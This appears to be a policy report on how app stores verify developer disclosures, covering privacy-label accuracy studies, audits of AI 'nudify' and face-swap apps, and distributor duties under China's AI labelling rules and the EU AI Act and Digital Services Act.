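Here *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each document mentions anything. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The result was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. Solving for *P*ₑ gives a chance agreement rate of roughly 52% for collection and 63% for sharing.

They also report that over 90% of apps had at least one category missing from the label. This figure is less reliable, since a single error by the language model is enough to put an app in that group. If the model were wrong about 5% of categories, it would make at least one mistake in about half of all apps (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%). The researchers also added to the count by assuming that a company shared every category it collected when its policy said only that it "may share" information.

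As with Apple's labels, a mismatch between the label and the privacy policy does not show which one is wrong. Sometimes the label discloses more than the policy. *PrivPRISM* describes an Italian crossword game with over a million downloads whose policy, about 100 words long, states that the developer collects no personal data. The game's label lists several types of data, including approximate location and device identifiers.

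In other cases both documents could be accurate. The privacy policy of the video player MX Player describes working with analytics and advertising companies. If all of them were service providers, the developer could still declare that the app shares no data.

*PrivPRISM* also searched the code of nearly 5,000 games and found signs of location access in 98.3% of them. This does not settle the matter either, because it is hard to believe that nearly every game tracks its players' location. Much of the location-access code probably came with libraries and may never run.

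The comparison did expose some failures of simple document checks. Google requires a working link to a privacy policy, but one game with more than 50 million downloads linked to a Google guideline page. Another game, with over 100 million downloads, linked to a policy in a different developer's name.

### One app with two labels

A gatekeeper could also compare a developer's answers in different stores. Khandelwal and colleagues did this in their 2023 study and found a 60% mismatch between Apple's and Google's labels, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 51.5%.

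The test was strict, since an app failed if only one of its two labels paired a data type with a purpose, such as location with advertising. Apple's form also differs from Google's in having no exemption for user consent, and the two versions of an app may contain different SDKs.

For 22% of the apps, the developer declared in one store that the app collected or shared data and in the other that it collected none. KineMaster, a video editor with over 400 million downloads on Google Play, had a Google label with no data collection and an Apple label that listed location and identifiers. Of these apps, 58% declared data only to Apple and 42% only to Google. Either company could find such contradictions by comparing the labels, without running the apps, but it still would not know which label to correct.

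### Why developers get the form wrong

For their 2024 study, Khandelwal and colleagues emailed developers whose labels contained odd combinations of answers or had changed substantially. They received 889 usable replies and analysed 225, by which point further replies were raising no new themes.

As on Apple's store, many developers did not know what their SDKs collected. Some used Google's own advertising or analytics tools but declared no collection, because they thought Google was the one collecting the data and it wasn't their responsibility. One had built an app with AppsGeyser, an automatic app-building service, and could not find out what code the app contained. Another company's administrator, who was not a native English speaker, misunderstood the word "ephemerally", so the data the company had declared did not appear on its label. Several complained that the rules kept changing.

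In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, Khedkar and colleagues (2024) studied the problem through app code. According to the summary in *PrivPRISM*, they found that developers struggle because Google's definitions are abstract and because they have no automated tool for identifying which data the system functions collect.

Other developers declared too much, and some did so on purpose. One said it listed phone numbers and other data that its apps did not collect, because declaring everything was safer. Another declared data collection because Google would not otherwise publish the app. In the May 2023 data, the developers of more than 3,500 apps had ticked at least six of the seven purposes for every data type they listed.

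Of the developers who told the researchers they collected no data, 41% had a label declaring that they did. Some of these labels were probably right, since the developers may have been thinking only of their own code.

### What Google checks

These developers were responding to real checks. Google does not systematically verify labels, but it looks for undeclared data. One developer forwarded a 2022 notice in which Google reported detecting "user data transmitted off device that you have not disclosed". If the developer did not correct the form by August 22, Google would reject updates to the app and might take further action. Google told another developer that its app collected "Device or other IDs". The developer said it used no advertising or analytics tools and could not work out why the app had been flagged.

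Google also sells a more thorough version of this service, called Checks. It monitors an app's permissions, network traffic and SDKs, and shows the developer any evidence that the form or privacy policy is wrong. So Google already has software that can do much of what the researchers did. Khandelwal and colleagues worry that charging for it puts small developers at a disadvantage.

Recordings from the free checks can expose undeclared data, but no number of them can prove that an app never sends data the developer has declared. Developers can therefore declare too much without risk, but may have their app rejected if they declare too little. If a gatekeeper tested AI safety disclosures in the same way, developers would have a similar reason to disclose every conceivable risk, and users would learn little about which risks are likely.

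None of these studies measures the effect of Google's enforcement directly, and the indirect evidence is weak. The share of apps with discrepancies stayed at about 81% from March to September 2023. Between March and June, 81 apps became free of discrepancies, while 72 that previously had none developed at least one.

About 40% of apps with a label changed it at least once between June 2022 and May 2023. About 45,000 developers added data collection to their labels and 44,000 removed it. For data sharing, 37,000 added it and 42,000 removed it. Notices about undeclared data were probably not the main reason for these changes, since they should have led many more developers to add data collection than to remove it.

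Google may have removed some apps for false labels. By September 2023, 225 of the apps that Arkalakis and colleagues were following had disappeared from the store, and 213 of these (95%) had shown discrepancies in March, compared with 81% of all the apps. But Google may also have removed them for other violations, or their developers may have abandoned them.

A proper test would compare apps whose developers received a notice with similar apps whose developers did not. Only Google has a full record of who received one.

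## AI apps in the app stores

Apple and Google review apps before they publish them, so a check on AI safety disclosures would probably become part of that review. How much the check could achieve depends on what the reviewers see, how long they have and what the stores ask AI developers to declare. Both stores already ban AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, and outsiders have tested how well the ban works.

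### How app review works

A developer submits the finished app to Apple along with a description, screenshots, a privacy label, answers to age-rating questions and, if the app needs a login, an account for the reviewers. For some apps, Apple also checks further documents. *App Review*, an Apple help page for developers, asks for regulatory clearance if an app works with medical hardware, and for authorisation if it streams other companies' content.

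Software and people then examine the app. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes systems that compare apps with one another, search for known patterns of abuse and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Google reports running more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and it continues to check apps after publication. It doesn't list the checks, so the number is little evidence of whether any of them concern AI.

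Apple's reviewers approve one version of an app's code. In an AI app, that code may be little more than a text box and an upload button. The model usually runs on a server, often together with the filter that blocks forbidden requests and the menu of image styles. The developer can replace any of these after approval without changing the code on the phone, so Apple receives no update to review.

Some developers exploit this. They might submit an ordinary photo editor, then switch on a feature that undresses people in photos a week after approval. Apple calls such tactics "bait-and-switch", and in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after review to commit financial fraud. It also rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features.

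### The workload

According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed 9,100,620 submissions during the year and rejected 2,093,244 (23%). Many submissions were updates or repeat attempts, since the store held only about 2.2 million apps. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

About 65% of the rejected submissions broke Apple's performance rules, which cover problems like crashes and unfinished features. Only 7% broke the safety rules. A submission can break several rules. Apple also cited over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, about 5% of all the submissions it reviewed.

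Some of those 443,000 may have had false privacy labels, but Apple doesn't report how many, or how many labels developers corrected as a result. Google doesn't report corrections either. It blocked over 1.75 million apps in 2025 for violating its policies and stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. It doesn't publish the total number of submissions, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate. Publishing the number of corrections would be useful, since researchers have found errors in a large share of labels in both stores.

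Neither company's figures for 2025 include the number of reviewers. The best available count for Apple is an old one, about 500, from testimony in Epic v. Apple, the 2021 trial over the App Store's rules. With that number and 250 working days a year, the average workload in 2025 would have been:

9,100,620 / (500 × 250) ≈ 73 submissions per reviewer per day

That leaves between six and seven minutes for each submission in an eight-hour day. If Apple has doubled its review staff since 2021, reviewers have about 13 minutes. The time varies a lot between submissions, because software can deal with routine updates and leave people more time for new apps. Still, no reviewer could type a thousand prompts into a chatbot in that time, so any test on that scale would have to be automated.

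### What the stores ask AI apps to disclose

Neither store has a safety label for AI apps. Their existing rules ask for less, and each covers a different part of the problem.

Since November 2025, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) have required developers to tell users clearly and get their permission before an app shares personal data with another company's AI. Apple can check for this sharing by recording the app's traffic if the phone sends the user's words directly to the AI company, but not if they go through the developer's server first.

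An app can follow this rule and still be dangerous. For the Tech Transparency Project's April 2026 report *Dangerous by Design*, testers uploaded a photo of a clothed woman to an iPhone app called Uncensored AI. The app showed them a notice that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, might process their chats and images, which is the kind of information Apple wants users to have. They accepted and asked to see the woman topless, and the app produced the image. Its Tokyo-based developer confirmed using Grok to generate images and said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". If that is true, the developer could not have written an accurate safety disclosure, just as app makers who don't know what data their SDKs collect can't write accurate privacy labels.

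Age ratings are closer to a safety disclosure, because they describe what an app shows its users. Developers answer questions about how often an app contains things like sexual content or violence, and the answers determine the rating. Apple revised its system in 2025 and told developers to take chatbots and AI assistants into account. These questions are difficult to answer for a generative app, where the frequency of nudity depends on what users request and what the filter blocks. A developer might answer "none" in good faith because the app contains no nude images until a user generates one.

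Google also has a policy on AI-generated content. Apps must prevent users from generating content that the store prohibits and let them report offensive output from inside the app. The policy doesn't require developers to publish evidence that they comply. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, contrast this policy with Apple's guidelines, which in May 2026 had no specific safety rule for generative AI and relied on general bans on pornographic and offensive material.

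So a developer can publish a chatbot in either store without disclosing a single test result. (China's rules do make app stores check some of an AI app's paperwork.)

### Searching for "nudify" apps

A "nudify" app uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. Some edit the photo directly, while face-swapping apps put the person's face on a picture of somebody else's naked body. The Tech Transparency Project tested such apps twice in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the project as the research arm of the non-profit Campaign for Accountability.

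For its first report, *Broken Promises*, in January, the group searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist and asked for nude versions, using only free features. In April the group selected apps more systematically. It searched each store for seven terms from new accounts and downloaded the first ten apps for each term, including sponsored ones. Many apps appeared more than once, leaving 46 different apps from Apple and 49 from Google.

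| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple apps that could undress women | 47 | 18 of 46 |
| Google apps that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 |
| Downloads of these apps | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue of these apps | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Apple removed afterwards | 28 (27 by the group's count) | 15 |
| Apps Google removed afterwards | 31 | 7 |

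The January apps amount to 64 different products, since 38 were in both stores. The download and revenue figures are estimates by the analytics firm AppMagic and cover all uses of the apps, so most of the 705 million downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity. DreamFace, for example, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos.

The app counts have a weakness too, because the group included apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Google's rules prohibit sexually suggestive poses in minimal clothing, but it is debatable whether a bikini picture breaks them. Kindroid, an AI companion app, refused to produce a topless picture but then produced one in a bikini, and its developer replied that the filter had worked as designed. The group judged other apps only by the image styles on their home screens, because the features cost money.

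DreamFace is one of the clearest cases. Its terms of service prohibited sexually explicit content, but when asked for a video of a clothed woman taking off her top and dancing, the app made one without any warning. It was rated for ages 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up on the App Store. Another app, AI Dress Up, blurred the nude image it made and showed a notice that it had detected adult content, but let the user tap to see the picture. Google Play rated it suitable for everyone. In April the group counted 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors.

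A rating of 9 and up is a claim about what an app will show a child. One request was enough to disprove that claim for DreamFace, because the app had a weak filter or none.

### A more careful audit

Daffalla and colleagues, at Cornell and Georgetown universities, examined how many ordinary face-swapping apps could do the same thing. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, of which 155 worked properly and let the user supply both pictures. In each of these apps, they tried four times to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated images of a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

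| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) |
| Allowed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rule on generative AI may explain why apps on Google Play did better. But the two stores also have different apps from different developers, and 41 apps on Google Play did not follow the rule at all.

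None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned making nude images, so comparing an app's description with its privacy policy or terms would not have exposed the problem. The developers had left out what their apps could do, mostly without stating anything false. The researchers also found no significant link between the uses an app advertised and whether it passed.

Of the 16 apps that allowed only some of the swaps, twelve refused the picture of the light-skinned woman but accepted at least one of the others. A reviewer who tried only that picture would have passed all twelve. Both the iPhone and Android versions of Reface, the most popular app in the sample, were among them, and accepted only the picture of the man with darker skin. Reface's lawyer had told the Tech Transparency Project that Google investigated the app after the January report and found it "in full compliance with all Google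 Play policies". Google may have tested it with different pictures, or may only have looked at the styles the app offers.

### What the stores did

After each report, Apple and Google removed some of the apps. Apple also warned other developers to fix theirs. Some fixes worked, at least partly. When the group retested DreamFace for the April report, the app no longer produced nudity but still produced bikini pictures. Removing individual apps did not clear such apps from the search results, however. Less than three months after the first report, about 40% of the apps the group tested from each store could still undress women.

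The stores' own search and advertising systems promoted nudify apps. An advertisement for one was the top result in three of the seven Apple searches. When the testers typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw" (not safe for work), which led to more such apps. Google showed the testers a row of sponsored apps, one of which offered to "take off your clothes" from an uploaded photo.

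In May, 55 civil society groups sent a letter calling on US state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed it. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, was the first to act. On July 16 he sent each company a cease-and-desist letter, naming eight apps on the App Store and five on Google Play. Most of the apps' advertising described them as face-swapping tools.

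The letters focused on money. According to TechSpot, they accused the companies of helping to sell illegal sexual deepfakes, because both stores host the apps, handle the payments and keep a share. California law forbids knowingly helping to create such images. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that the letters said both companies had been on notice about the payments for almost a year. An argument based on payments doesn't require the city to show that either company reviewed the apps badly.

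Apple replied that it had always prohibited such apps. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple had removed three of the eight and was closing their developers' accounts. It had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal, which leaves one app unaccounted for. Google said it takes action against apps that people report for breaking its rules.

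The letters set a 28-day deadline, which passed in mid-August. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) says the companies had until then to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, while InternetUA says they had to contact the city by then. No lawsuit against either company, or settlement with one, appears to have been made public since. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), published on December 3 by a campaigner who wants attorneys general to pursue the stores, still lists the San Francisco action only as letters. On September 9, Chiu (2026) wrote to Meta about a related problem, advertisements involving AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

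On October 16, Apple published new guidelines against harmful content and deceptive review practices, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). One now explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that another, numbered 2.5.19, targets apps that hide their real purpose until after approval, and that Apple can expel their developers from its developer programme.

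Sherman dismisses the change because Apple's rules already banned these apps. The criticism is mostly fair, though a clearer rule makes it harder for a developer to claim not to have known. Sherman writes that about two weeks later the magazine Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Many may have been in the stores before the new rules, so the number is weak evidence of the rules' effect.

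### Too little capacity, or too little reason to look?

With 73 submissions per reviewer per day, some bad apps will get through. Outsiders also see only Apple's failures, because they can't count the many nudify apps it says it has proactively rejected. An app may have changed after it passed review, and face-swapping tools have many harmless uses.

But the outside testers had far fewer resources than Apple or Google. The Tech Transparency Project needed a phone, a new account and seven search terms. For the university audit, three researchers tested 155 apps by hand. At an hour per app, the audit would take one person about four weeks. The researchers paid to use 78 of the apps, at an average of between $5 and $8, so they probably spent less than $500. Apple and Google could run the same tests every month without paying the fees.

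The stores would not have to test all nine million submissions this way. They could find the obvious candidates by searching for "face swap", and they know which apps appear when somebody types "undress". In April, Apple's search box suggested nothing for "nudify", which may mean Apple had already blocked the word from suggestions. A full search for it still returned apps that removed women's clothes.

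Lack of capacity is therefore a poor explanation for the apps at the top of the search results, though a better one for apps that hide the feature well or whose filters fail only on certain pictures.

Removing the apps would probably cost the stores almost nothing, although lost revenue is the usual alternative explanation. Both stores take up to 30% of what users pay inside apps, and they also sell advertisements. If AppMagic's $117 million is what users paid, the stores' share would be at most about $35 million, spread over several years and two companies, and some of it came from harmless features.

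Sherman cites a much larger figure from a later Tech Transparency Project investigation, which reportedly found that Apple and Google made a combined $3.9 billion from nudify apps. That total includes Grok, which people subscribe to for many reasons, and which the group left out of its count in April because the app had refused to undress anyone. The figure still shows where the commission could affect a store's judgement, since a store could lose much more revenue by expelling a popular chatbot over one bad feature than by expelling a small face-swapping app.

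Paywalls also make the apps harder to test. Of the apps that allowed all four nude swaps, 56% charged for access, compared with 30% of the apps that refused them all. An outsider who tries only free features will miss many of the apps that allow all four, and the store earns a commission on payments to those apps.

A weak incentive to look for these apps explains the evidence better than a wish to protect the income from them. Both companies removed apps quickly once a journalist or campaign group gave them a list, which they would have had little reason to do if they valued the commission highly. Until then, an undetected app cost them nothing and brought in a little money. Apple removed 360 apps for sexual and pornographic content in all of 2025, and 28 in January 2026 in response to a single report.

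If a court ever accepted the argument in San Francisco's letters that taking a commission amounts to helping the developer, the stores would have a reason to test apps after approval, using ordinary accounts that the developer's server can't distinguish from a customer's.

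## Laws that make distributors check AI paperwork

Apple and Google have had little reason to look for dangerous AI apps before somebody complains. A legal duty to check would give them a reason, and both China and the European Union (EU) have created such duties for some AI products. China's rules already apply to app stores, while the EU's main rule for distributors of AI systems starts in December 2027.

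### China's labels for AI-generated content

Since September 1, 2025, China has required companies to label what their AI services generate. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English translation of the rules in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, describes two kinds of label. An *explicit label* is visible or audible, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An *implicit label* is stored in the file's metadata and records that AI made the content, which company provided the service, and a reference number.

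Article 7 requires app stores to ask developers, when reviewing an app, whether it offers generative AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labelling. The article doesn't specify which materials or how closely the store must check them.

Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, publishes a list of what its own store wants. If users can't export AI-generated files from the app, the developer uploads screenshots that show the explicit labels. If they can, the developer uploads a written statement about labelling instead. The developer of a generative AI app must also provide:

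- a screenshot from the government's algorithm filing system that shows the service's entry
- a security assessment report
- a screenshot showing that the authorities have passed or approved that report

These are all document checks. The developer chooses the screenshots, and the labelling statement is a self-report.

A store could test the labels themselves in a few minutes. A reviewer would ask the app for a picture, look for the caption, save the file and read its metadata. Dangerous answers may be rare, but a label should appear every time, so one unlabelled file is strong evidence against the developer's statement.

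Checking for the explicit label is less reliable, because the law allows exceptions. The label is mandatory only for content that might confuse or mislead the public. A provider may also supply a file without it if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The implicit label has no such exceptions, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an Oxford China Policy Lab study of the first ten months of enforcement. A missing implicit label is therefore a clear violation.

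### The filings behind the labels

The labelling rules build on an older system in which companies register their algorithms with the state. Registration began in March 2022 with algorithms that recommend content. Within ten working days of launch, a company had to submit things like its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains.

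In January 2023 China extended the system to "deep synthesis", which covers most AI that generates text, images, sound or video. Article 13 of those rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), already required app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing. If a store found a problem, it had to refuse the app, warn the developer, remove the app from sale or take similar action.

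That summer, two weeks before further rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store in one day, Shen reported in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Gizmodo published part of the notice to OpenCat's developer, in which Apple wrote that the app was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permit". The missing permit was enough reason to remove the app, so Apple did not have to find out whether OpenCat gave harmful answers or whether its developer had described it honestly. This made it practical to remove a hundred apps at once.

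China's generative AI rules require a provider to file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A developer who builds an app on another company's filed model registers the app with a local CAC office. By the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

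A store can look up an entry in seconds, but confirming that an app uses the model named in its paperwork is harder. Huawei accepts a partner company's algorithm filing along with a cooperation agreement. The developer could later switch its server to an unfiled model without changing either document.

China's newest rules cover AI companions, apps that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them. Since July 15, 2026, providers have had to assess the safety of such a service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, the protection of minors and what the service does when a user is in extreme distress. Providers send their reports to the provincial regulator,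 which reviews them in writing every year. The app store only has to verify that the provider has completed the assessment and any required filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the stores as "deputised".

So a public official reads at least some of the process claims that a store could not confirm. These checks may not always be careful. OCPL notes that the AI registers depend on provincial assessments that differ in rigour, and ChinaTalk's sources described the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing. Officials look for danger to users, but the companion rules also ban content that undermines national unity or violates "socialist core values", so an approval partly certifies that a service is politically acceptable.

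### Enforcement since September 2025

In November 2025, less than three months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC acted against a batch of apps. According to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, some had no explicit labels on their output or in exported files, and some had missing or misplaced implicit labels. The CAC summoned the operators, ordered corrections and had apps removed from the stores.

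A reviewer could have found most of these faults by using the apps for a few minutes. But some of the apps may have entered the stores before Article 7 applied, so the faults don't prove that the stores' new checks failed.

The next penalties to become public came in April 2026, when the CAC penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI over labelling, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). All three are well-known products of TikTok's creator, ByteDance, which almost certainly knew the rules. OCPL found that providers label their output but that commercial interests shape how they do it. Dreamina, for example, puts a visible mark on free users' pictures but lets paying customers have them without it. The exception for users who accept responsibility may make this legal.

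Also in April, the CAC began a wider campaign against AI products with missing filings, weak filters or faulty labels. 王 (2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, reports that the authorities had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents by July. A Hong Kong account of the same announcement, 信報財經新聞's *網信辦清朗行動第一階段處置違規AI產品1.4萬款*, uses a broader word meaning "dealt with", so the number removed may be smaller. The figure comes from the regulator and doesn't count apps in stores separately.

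The announcement also mentioned that Huawei's store had introduced a special review of generative AI filings and labels. That was ten months after Article 7 took effect. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting and were rechecking apps they already listed. Apple did not add a page for declarations about generative AI in mainland China until November 2026, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Apple may have asked developers for the same information in other ways before then, but the dates suggest the stores took up the duty slowly and under pressure from the campaign.

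One reason may be that no regulator appears to have announced a penalty against a store for skipping the Article 7 check. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the labelling rules set no penalties of their own and leave the authorities to apply other laws.

China does punish gatekeepers in other sectors for failing to check documents. In April 2026 its market regulator fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan (roughly $500 million) for failing to check food sellers' licences, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. The CAC also has some leverage over Chinese app stores, because they must file their business details with it. Its first list of filings, in 2023, named 26 stores, but Apple's was missing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores*.

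### Article 24 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists laws on products like medical devices, machinery and toys, and AI can be high-risk when it serves as a safety component of such a product.

Article 24 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of distributors of high-risk AI systems. These duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for the products under Annex I, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027. Most chatbots, image generators and companion apps are not high-risk, so Article 24 will not apply to them.

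Before offering a high-risk system, a distributor must verify that it carries a CE marking, which a provider (usually the developer) uses to show that a product meets EU requirements. The distributor must also check that the system comes with instructions for use and a copy of the provider's declaration of conformity. Finally, it must verify that the provider has given its name and contact address and has a quality management system, meaning written procedures for work such as design, testing and handling data.

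The quality management system differs from the other items on this list because checking it means checking whether a company follows its own procedures, and a distributor has no access to the company's offices or records. Most distributors will probably ask for a certificate or a written assurance, which makes this another document check.

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, examines the tool, signs the declaration and attaches the marking, and the distributor then checks that both are there. Some biometric systems and many medical devices need an outside assessor. Even a self-assessed declaration is worth more than a privacy label, because a provider that signs it takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance.

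The instructions for use come closest to a safety disclosure, since they must state the system's accuracy and its known risks. A distributor must check that the system comes with instructions, but it doesn't have to test whether the accuracy figure is right.

### "Reason to consider"

One duty in Article 24 concerns whether the system itself complies with the act. A distributor must not offer a high-risk system if it considers, or "has reason to consider", based on the information it holds, that the system fails the act's requirements. If the system is already on sale, the distributor must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does. If the system also poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the distributor must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities.

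Suppose an app store lists a hiring tool described in its instructions as equally accurate for men and women. The documents are in order, so the store may offer it. Then a university sends the store test results in which the tool rejects women twice as often as men with identical CVs. The store now has reason to consider that the tool breaks the rules, and the duty applies even if the store says it didn't believe the results.

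But if nobody sends such results and the store runs no tests, it has no information and therefore no duty to act. Tests may reveal faults that create that duty, so a cautious lawyer might advise against them. The store would then act only on outsiders' reports, as Apple and Google mostly did with "nudify" apps.

The strength of this disincentive depends on what counts as information in the store's possession. Stores already hold reviewers' notes, complaints, recordings of network traffic and millions of user reviews. If an unread complaint counts, a store would have to search its own records, and ignorance would protect it much less. Courts have yet to decide this, because the duty has not started. A distributor that breaches Article 24 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

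### Who counts as a distributor

The act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or the importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. The definition does not mention app stores, model hubs or cloud marketplaces.

An app store seems to count as a distributor. Apple reviews an app, hosts it, delivers it to the user's phone and often collects the payment, which is at least as much as an ordinary shop does. The counterargument is that the developer supplies the app and Apple only runs the marketplace. EU law often treats online marketplaces as intermediaries with their own duties, and the AI Act leaves the existing liability rules for intermediaries in place. The case for treating a store as a distributor looks stronger if it approves every app, but a court could decide either way.

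A store might also count as an *importer*, a company in the EU that places a system on the market there under the name of a provider based outside the EU. If an American developer sells a hiring app in Europe through a store's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary could fit that description. Importers must verify more than distributors do, including that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and written the technical documentation.

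Article 24 mostly doesn't apply to model hubs, because it covers high-risk AI systems and the act distinguishes systems from models. Weights on Hugging Face become a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface, and the system is high-risk only if its intended purpose makes it so. A general-purpose language model whose model card mentions no such purpose would not be covered. If someone uploaded a complete program for ranking job applicants, the hub might be its distributor, even if the program were free and open source.

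A cloud marketplace's duties depend largely on what it sells and under whose name. A company that resells another firm's finished hiring tool to European employers looks like a traditional distributor. If it puts its own name on the tool, it takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. If it only hosts the listing while the seller deals with the customer, its position resembles an app store's. If it sells only access to a model through an endpoint, there may be no AI system until the customer builds one.

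### Traders' details under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms, already requires app stores to do some checks. Articles 30 and 31 apply to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders, whatever the product.

Under Article 30, a platform must collect a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment details and any trade register number before the trader can sell there. The trader must also certify that it will offer only products and services that comply with EU law. The platform must then make "best efforts" to assess whether all this information is reliable and complete, by consulting free official databases or asking for supporting documents. The trader remains liable for the accuracy of the information.

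A platform can check a company's name against a trade register, but it cannot check the company's promise to obey the law that way. Article 30 is therefore most useful for identifying who is behind an app. Knowing the developer's identity would help a regulator pursue the maker of a nudify app, but it would not reveal what the app does.

Under Article 31, the platform must make its best efforts to assess whether a trader has supplied the product information that EU law requires. Once the product is on sale, the platform must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether an official database lists it as illegal. These random checks will be of little use for AI systems until the authorities have identified some as illegal and published the results in machine-readable form. The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, which should at least show when a provider has recalled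 one.

These articles clearly apply to Apple's and Google's stores, where consumers buy apps and subscriptions from companies. In February 2025 Apple began removing apps from its EU stores if their developers had not declared whether they were traders. The articles probably don't cover most of Hugging Face, because people there mainly share models free with other developers. Cloud marketplaces sell mainly to businesses, which don't count as consumers.

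### Should a gatekeeper answer for the truth?

In both China and the EU, the gatekeeper checks mainly that documents exist, and somebody else answers for what they contain:

| Rule | What the gatekeeper checks | Who answers for the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's labelling rules, Article 7 | Whether the app offers generative AI; labelling materials | The developer |
| China's filing rules | Proof of filing and security assessment | The developer, with some state review |
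| AI Act, Article 24 | CE marking, declaration, instructions, provider's details | The provider, sometimes with an outside assessor |
| DSA, Article 30 | The trader's identity and promise to obey the law | The trader |
| DSA, Article 31 | Required product information; official databases | The trader and the authorities |

There are good reasons for this division of labour. An assessor or a regulator can demand training records and question the engineers, but an app store sees only the finished app. Document checks are cheap enough to apply to all of the millions of submissions Apple reviews each year. And if stores were liable for every false statement by a developer, they might turn away small developers whose claims would be expensive to verify.

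A distributor's power to remove a product also helps the state reach developers who would ignore a regulator's letter. This can require little judgement from the distributor. For example, after a Chinese ministry found that an app broke the rules on personal data, Apple told the developer in a 2026 notice that the ministry would demand the app's removal unless the app complied by April 20, and that compliance was the developer's responsibility.

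Supporters of the Chinese system add that no single check has to be perfect, because another may catch what it misses. A 2025 commentary published by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes a closed loop in which the AI service adds the label, the app store reviews the service, the social media platform looks for the label and the user declares that the content is AI-generated. In practice the later checks are weak. A screenshot strips the metadata from a picture, and the platform must then rely on detection software. OCPL cites commercial detectors that recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images with AI edits. Weak detection makes it more important for the app store to catch services that don't label at all.

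Privacy labels are the first evidence against relying on documents. Developers must complete them to get published, and often do so wrongly. A store that checks for a CE marking or a labelling statement gives developers the same incentive to provide one, whether or not it is true.

The documents also differ in who, if anyone, has independently checked the developer's claims. An official may have read the assessment behind a Chinese filing, and an outside assessor may have reviewed a medical device before it received its marking. But the declaration for a hiring tool usually rests on the developer's own assessment. Splitting the work between a gatekeeper and an assessor does not help much if the developer assesses itself.

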